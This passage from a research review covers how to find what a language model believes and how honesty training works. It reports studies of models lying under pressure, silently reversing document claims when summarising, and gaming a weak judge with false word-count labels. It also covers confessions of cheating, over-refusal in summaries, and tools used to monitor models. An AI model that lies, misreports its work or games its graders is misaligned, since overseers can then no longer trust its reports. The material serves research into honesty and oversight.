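The researchers also tried to get the models to answer truthfully. Three methods worked most reliably: showing the model 16 honest answers to unrelated questions, finetuning it to be honest on other topics, and having it continue a plain document instead of replying as a chatbot. Some of these also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers.

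Prompting with a plain document may reveal a character's belief rather than the model's own. For Qwen3-32B, the document was an imaginary report in which a "Chinese AI" avoids the question, an analyst criticises the reply, and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer. The model then writes that answer. When false claims appeared in these texts, the model often presented them as what a censored system would say. So the model seems to keep two versions and link each to a type of speaker, much as a source-tracking model would. Casademunt and colleagues describe the facts as knowledge the model has learned to suppress, but they could also be described as one character's beliefs, and the censored claims as another's. The self-classification results favour the first description, since the model called its false answers false without a prompt that cast it as someone else. But a request to check facts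 may also bring out a fact-checking character.

### Turning activations into text

A probe answers only the question its designers trained it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One part turns an activation *h* into a written explanation *z*, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

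loss = ‖*h* − rebuilt(*z*)‖²

An explanation scores well on this loss if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation, and the trained tools recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. Nobody has to label what the activation means, but an explanation can score well without being true.

The tool can reveal beliefs that a model doesn't mention. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The tool's explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

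But the explanations also contain false details. For example, an explanation of a text about a historical dynasty might wrongly describe the text as naming a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's beliefs that way, so they looked for indirect evidence. Mentions of the model suspecting a test were more common in actual tests than in conversations with real users, and less common when the researchers made a test more realistic.

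It is harder to tell whose belief an explanation describes. Before the main training, the tool learned to summarise the text the model had just read. If that text contains both biographies, an explanation that mentions Toronto could describe B's claim, the model's prediction of the next word or the model's own view. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't test whether their tool distinguishes between these. An experimenter could test this with the stories about Anna's cup, where both the colour Anna believes is real and the actual colour are known.

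Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic already bases monitors of its models on tools that translate activations into text, but doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company wants better ones partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models do.

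### Is there a single belief to find?

All these methods assume that the model has a belief of its own. If Andreas is right that only the agents a model imitates have beliefs, the methods may be looking for something that doesn't exist. A model that predicts text has to represent what A and B would each write, but it may have no belief of its own about where the woman was born. A direct translator would then have nothing to translate, and a probe that found A's claim wouldn't be overlooking the model's own belief.

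Farquhar and colleagues want access to whatever in a model's weights lets it make successful predictions, whether or not it should be called a belief, but they are pessimistic about finding it without labels. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few properties that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that tracks the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such properties, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Stricter consistency tests might not help, since those beliefs are largely consistent too.

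A better reason to expect models to represent the truth separately is that it helps them predict what people write. A drug's real effects, for example, influence what patients, doctors and journalists write about it, even when they disagree. A model that represents those effects can predict all three groups more accurately than one that only stores what each group tends to claim. In the vault example, the predictor needs information about the tampering to predict the camera's picture correctly, whoever is watching.

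This argument is much weaker for the novelist. Her real birthplace affects hardly anything in the training data except what the two biographers wrote, so a model gains almost nothing from having its own view of it. So whether there is a single belief to find may depend on the subject. A model could have a stable belief about arithmetic, which would explain why probes could read the right sums from Bob's prompts, but have only other people's claims about an obscure person.

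A model whose answers change with the prompt may still have beliefs. People also answer differently when someone rewords a question, and others judge their beliefs partly by what they do, such as where they invest their savings. Models now act as well as answer questions. If a model writes code for a smart oven, the temperature in the code is evidence of what the model believes is right, even if it gives a different temperature when asked directly.

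Al Zami and colleagues count a model as believing whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie, a working definition they take from the benchmark they tested. This makes belief measurable, but it treats the Assistant's belief as the model's. They also note a gap in the definition that Marks and colleagues had raised. A model could mislead a user without any character lying, by switching to a character who really doesn't know the answer. To catch this, a monitor would have to detect information that the model has and the current character lacks.

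## What does this mean for training models to be truthful?

A developer who wants a truthful model could want it to say what is true, to report accurately what each source claims, or to say what it believes. Suppose A wrote that the novelist was born in Tokyo and B wrote Toronto. B is right, but the model believes A. If the model answers "Tokyo", it is honest but wrong, and if it answers "Toronto", it is right but dishonest. If it answers that A gives Tokyo and B gives Toronto, it reports both sources accurately, regardless of where the novelist was born or what the model believes.

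Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define two of these targets in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the answer the model considers most probable. They prove that the two are the same for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, because its best guesses are then always right. Current models often guess wrong, so the two can still differ.

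### Succeeding at one target and failing at another

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy from honesty by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most frontier models of the time did well on truthfulness tests but still lied fairly often when pressured to. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* points out that there are few reported results for newer models, so honesty may have started to improve with scale since then.

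Accurate reporting of sources can even get worse as models improve in other ways. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, had models summarise 940 pairs of short documents. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were the same except that one claim agreed with what models have learned and the other contradicted it. A faithful summary reports the claim either way, though it may add a separate disclaimer. The researchers measured

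gap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents − faithful summaries of contradicting documents

where both terms are percentages. The gap was positive in every model, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. It was 7.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 26.1 in the 70-billion-parameter version. On subjective topics, where models have no confident belief to defend, their summaries were mostly faithful.

Much of the gap appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. On safety-related topics, Tulu-3 70B wrote faithful summaries of contradicting documents 90.9% of the time before DPO and 36.3% afterwards. The share of summaries that reported the opposite of the document, with no sign of the change, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalise a model for passing on harmful claims, even in a summary.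 This can't fully explain the gap, because DPO still added 11.5 points to it in a training run without safety data.

The gap also combines very different failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related topics it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. A refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't leave the reader with a false idea of what the document claims.

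### Why truthfulness might spread from one topic to another

The best-known early test of the first target is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021. It asks questions with popular wrong answers, such as whether blood type affects personality. Lin and her colleagues found that models repeated human falsehoods and that larger models were generally less truthful, as one would expect if models learn to imitate people and larger ones imitate better. A follow-up in 2022 found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size.

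If a model just repeated whatever it had read most often, teaching it that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't improve its answers about the climate. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed a reason why it might. Truthful sources have features in common, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model can group them into a truthful persona. In effect, this adds a layer to the mixture formula:

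P(text) = Σ P(persona) × P(source | persona) × P(text | source)

The sum runs over all personas and sources. No source is right about everything, so a model couldn't learn truthfulness by imitating just one. But if the BBC and the New York Times belong to the same group, what a model has learned about one can affect its predictions about the other on a new topic.

Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model settles on a persona before it answers. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and trained a linear probe to predict whether each answer would be truthful, using only the model's activations on the question. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, reached about 65%, which was better than chance but far from reliable. The probe also beat chance on five of the six largest topics, so it wasn't only detecting which subjects Alpaca knew well.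 The researchers acknowledge that it may have detected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

They then finetuned Alpaca on some of the questions and tested it on others. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The last column comes from a separate set of common misconceptions.

| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
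|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of TruthfulQA that the researchers had left out of the finetuning. But the right answer to a TruthfulQA question is often "no", so the model may have partly learned to say "no". On the separate misconceptions, the gain from finetuning on truthful answers was only 5 points, well within the margin of error. The harm from finetuning on false answers carried over more clearly.

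### An arithmetic world with two kinds of author

To test whether the training data must contain a group of truthful sources, Joshi and colleagues created an artificial dataset of arithmetic equations. Each equation begins with the name of the agent who wrote it. Each operator has two meanings, and the researchers randomly chose which one was true. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, a truthful agent applying it to 3 and 2 writes 5, while an untruthful agent writes 1.

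Researchers trained small transformers on equations from four agents. In one version, two agents used each operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was truthful in general. The researchers then trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the model would answer truthfully, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better, and its results varied less, in the first version, where the truthful agents formed a group.

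A second experiment tested the models' answers with seven agents, four of which never used the fourth operator in training. When the other three were two truthful agents and one untruthful agent, the model extended each of the four agents' records to the fourth operator, giving true answers for the most truthful of the four and false answers for the least truthful. When the other three had no such pattern, the model gave false answers for even the most truthful of the four, because the agent most similar to that one was wrong about the fourth operator.

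The model also kept both answers. Just before it answered, probes could read both the true and the false result from its activations with 79% to 100% accuracy, compared with less than 50% for the result of an unrelated operation. The agent's name seems to have determined which result the model gave. This is source tracking in a very simple setting. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it may explain why finetuning for truthfulness works with so few examples, since the model already has the right answer and only has to learn to give it.

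But the "true" meanings were true only because the researchers chose them to be. In the four-agent data, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would have produced the same kind of training set, with two consistent groups that disagree. The model learned which agents go together, which is useful for truthfulness only if the group a developer picks out is right.

### When the trusted group is wrong

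The experiments on learned trust and on coherent errors both suggest that sources that agree with each other can be persuasive even when they are all wrong. A forum post, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, describes a hypothetical model called LatGPT that has read vast amounts of church text and absorbed the church's official positions. If LatGPT denied that the earth goes round the sun, it would be reporting its sources accurately and stating its belief honestly. To get the right answer, it would have to question what it had learned, for example by checking which theory better predicts new astronomical observations.

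Finetuning on correct-looking answers may not make a model more truthful, because people have to decide which answers are correct. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 yes/no questions, and graders label the answers by expert consensus, which is right on 980 of them. A model that reports the consensus would match all 1,000 labels, while a model that reports the truth would match only 980.

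| | Labels follow consensus | The 20 questions removed | The 20 labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports consensus | 1,000 of 1,000 | 980 of 980 | 980 of 1,000 |
| Reports truth | 980 of 1,000 | 980 of 980 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

With the original labels, training favours the model that reports consensus, however many questions of the same kind the developer adds. Removing the 20 questions only produces a tie. To favour a model that reports the truth, the developer needs questions on which experts are wrong, with labels from a source other than those experts, such as a later experiment or a mathematical proof.

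The 20 wrong labels are coherent errors, unlike typing mistakes. Pretraining text contains a lot of information about what experts think, so a model can easily learn to predict the consensus.

The model that reports consensus is a version of the human simulator from the vault example, and Friedl and colleagues prove general results about such simulators. If a model can learn to predict the graders' mistakes, every model that does as well as possible under their grading is a simulator. If graders would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce a simulator. The second result assumes that training does not favour any model over another that does equally well. A real training process may favour the honest model, perhaps because a model already represents the truth and can report it more easily.

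*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tries to avoid depending on such labels by scoring a model's answer on how much it helps predict other models' answers. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this gives models an incentive to report their beliefs fully and honestly. Honest reporting is the third target, although the paper's title refers to truthfulness. If all the models had learned the expert consensus, their honest reports would repeat the same 20 mistakes.

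### What recent honesty training trains

Most of the recent honesty training also aims at the third target, often at only one part of it, a model's reports about its own conduct. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which researchers finetuned models to admit to earlier deception. The models' average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike the training data. In three of these, the researchers had first trained the models to lie.

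Casademunt and colleagues adapted this kind of data for their tests on censored Chinese models. The examples were either honest answers given after instructions to deceive or admissions of deception, all on topics unrelated to censorship. They counted how many verified facts each response mentioned and how many it contradicted. These counts measure truth, and they are evidence of honesty only because the models had apparently learned the facts.

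*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI rewards honesty separately from success. After finishing a task, the model writes a report, called a confession, on what it was supposed to do and whether it did it. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward the model earned on the task.

The idea is that an honest confession should be easier than a convincing lie. Suppose a real solution to a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. If a false confession would fool the judge 50% of the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. This seems plausible, because the model can point to exactly where it cheated.

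In one experiment, a weak judge graded both the main answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put labels such as "(12)" after sentences that were not that length. The judge got worse at noticing failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually they were almost perfectly accurate.

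To measure the effect more broadly, the OpenAI researchers gave another judge a definition of the misbehaviour in each test and had it check whether the confession admitted it. Training made clear admissions more common in most tests. But the researchers found no deliberate omissions in the confessions even before training, so training may mainly have made them more thorough. A confession also covers only what the model recognises as a failure, so the model that reports expert consensus has nothing to confess if it believes the experts.

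*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains a separate role, the observer, inside Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The correct answers come from samples of the assistant's behaviour, so nobody has to judge facts about the outside world. On five tests unlike the training data, covering behaviours such as sycophancy and lying under pressure, the observer averaged 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's general honesty finetuning scored 0.864, and the original assistant scored 0.776.

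Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefits from sharing Qwen's weights. Still, the training rewards accuracy about behaviour. In one test, an answer counts as a lie if it changes when the question comes with a dangerous context. The observer could learn to predict that change without learning which of the two answers the assistant believes.

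A broader approach is to train for several good traits at once. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train for traits including truthfulness, fairness, risk awareness and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains they didn't train on. Improvement across these traits is good news, but it doesn't show which of the three targets the model moved towards.

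### Is the model honest, or does it only score well?

A model could also behave honestly because it believes its grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used synthetic document finetuning to give versions of a model different beliefs about what its grader rewards. A checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning broke its promises 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. These beliefs made little difference in an earlier checkpoint. A high score on an honesty test could therefore reflect a model's beliefs about what the test's grader rewards.

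Correct labels may also contribute less to truthfulness than they seem to. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B infer the gender of bloggers from their writing. They trained some copies of the model on its correct conclusions and others on false ones, then tested them on Casademunt and colleagues' questions about censored topics. Four of the trained versions repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether their labels were true or false. Someone who tested only the versions trained on true labels might have attributed the improvement to honesty.

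In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, true and false answers had opposite effects. One possible reason is that popular misconceptions are typical of a certain kind of speaker, so training on them brings out that persona, while a wrong guess about a blogger's gender isn't typical of anyone in particular. If so, how finetuning generalizes depends on who would give such answers as well as on whether they are true.

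It is hard to test whether a model is honest without knowing what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue, and training may have changed its belief or just taught it a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models trained to misbehave, and for most of them found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They therefore built 13 test models and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs.

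### Learning a belief from how someone reacts

Developers can also accidentally change what a model says about its knowledge. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of about 340 reactions from the perspective of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as "I am incapable" or "I am capable", but almost never named the belief.

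The training changed more than the models' reactions. On a questionnaire about other matters, such as how they would explain an event or cope with it, the models chose the reply that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions also answered "I don't know" to factual questions about three to six times as often as those trained on the "capable" ones. The researchers counted only questions that both versions got right when "I don't know" wasn't an option, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Training a model to have a modest, self-doubting character could therefore make it say "I don't know" to questions it can answer correctly.

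Wu and colleagues also tested whether attributing the reactions to someone else would prevent this. They presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a person called Sam, as entries in a thought record, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the belief spread in Llama-3.1-8B.

| How the training text presented the reactions | Spread to other parts of the questionnaire |
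|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 |
| The model's thought record | 13.8 |
| Examples on a worksheet | 11.2 |

The sentences kept half of their effect even when they appeared on a worksheet. Training on Sam's thoughts changed the models' judgements about Sam more than their judgements about themselves, so the models retained some information about whose thoughts they were. But the change also spread to judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in the training text, so the source label weakened the effect without confining the belief to its source.

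These are beliefs in a limited sense. They affect a wide range of answers and persist, though less strongly, when the models play another role, but the researchers didn't test whether the models would defend them against contrary evidence.

### Labels, attribution and questions that experts get wrong

Developers could keep source labels in the training data. The arithmetic model could treat its agents differently because every equation started with a name, and models can't learn such distinctions if developers remove the names. Labels mainly help with the second target, reporting who claimed what, and the earlier citation experiments suggest that they work best right next to each claim. The reactions attributed to Sam show that developers shouldn't rely on a label to stop a model from absorbing a claim. Labels also can't correct a mistake that all the trusted sources share.

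Another proposal is to reward accurate attribution. This is easier to grade than truth, because a grader can check what B wrote by opening B's biography. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, B's claim is observable to the grader, while the woman's birthplace is latent. Preference training could include pairs in which the better summary reports a false claim accurately and adds a clearly separate correction. Gemma-3 27B already added such disclaimers to 24.4% of its summaries on safety-related topics. But a model could get a perfect attribution score by answering every question with "according to A" and never stating anything as fact, so developers would still have to reward direct answers to plain questions.

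The third proposal is to test models on questions that trusted sources get wrong. In the example with 1,000 questions, the model that reports consensus is 98% accurate overall but 0% accurate on the 20 questions where the consensus is wrong, so testers should report the two figures separately. Twenty questions are also too few to distinguish models with similar accuracy, since a model that guessed at random would get about ten right, give or take two. The questions have to be new to the model, because otherwise it could memorise the corrections and still repeat what trusted sources say on all other questions.

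Developers could find such questions by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking about claims that experts later abandoned. A question would be fair only if the older text already contained enough evidence to work out the right answer. Researchers could also invent a case in which a group of formal, usually reliable newspapers repeat the same false claim about a fictional town, while scattered letters and receipts record events that could only have happened if the claim were false. A model would repeat the newspapers' claim if it had only learned whom to trust, but might get the answer right if it had learned to weigh evidence.
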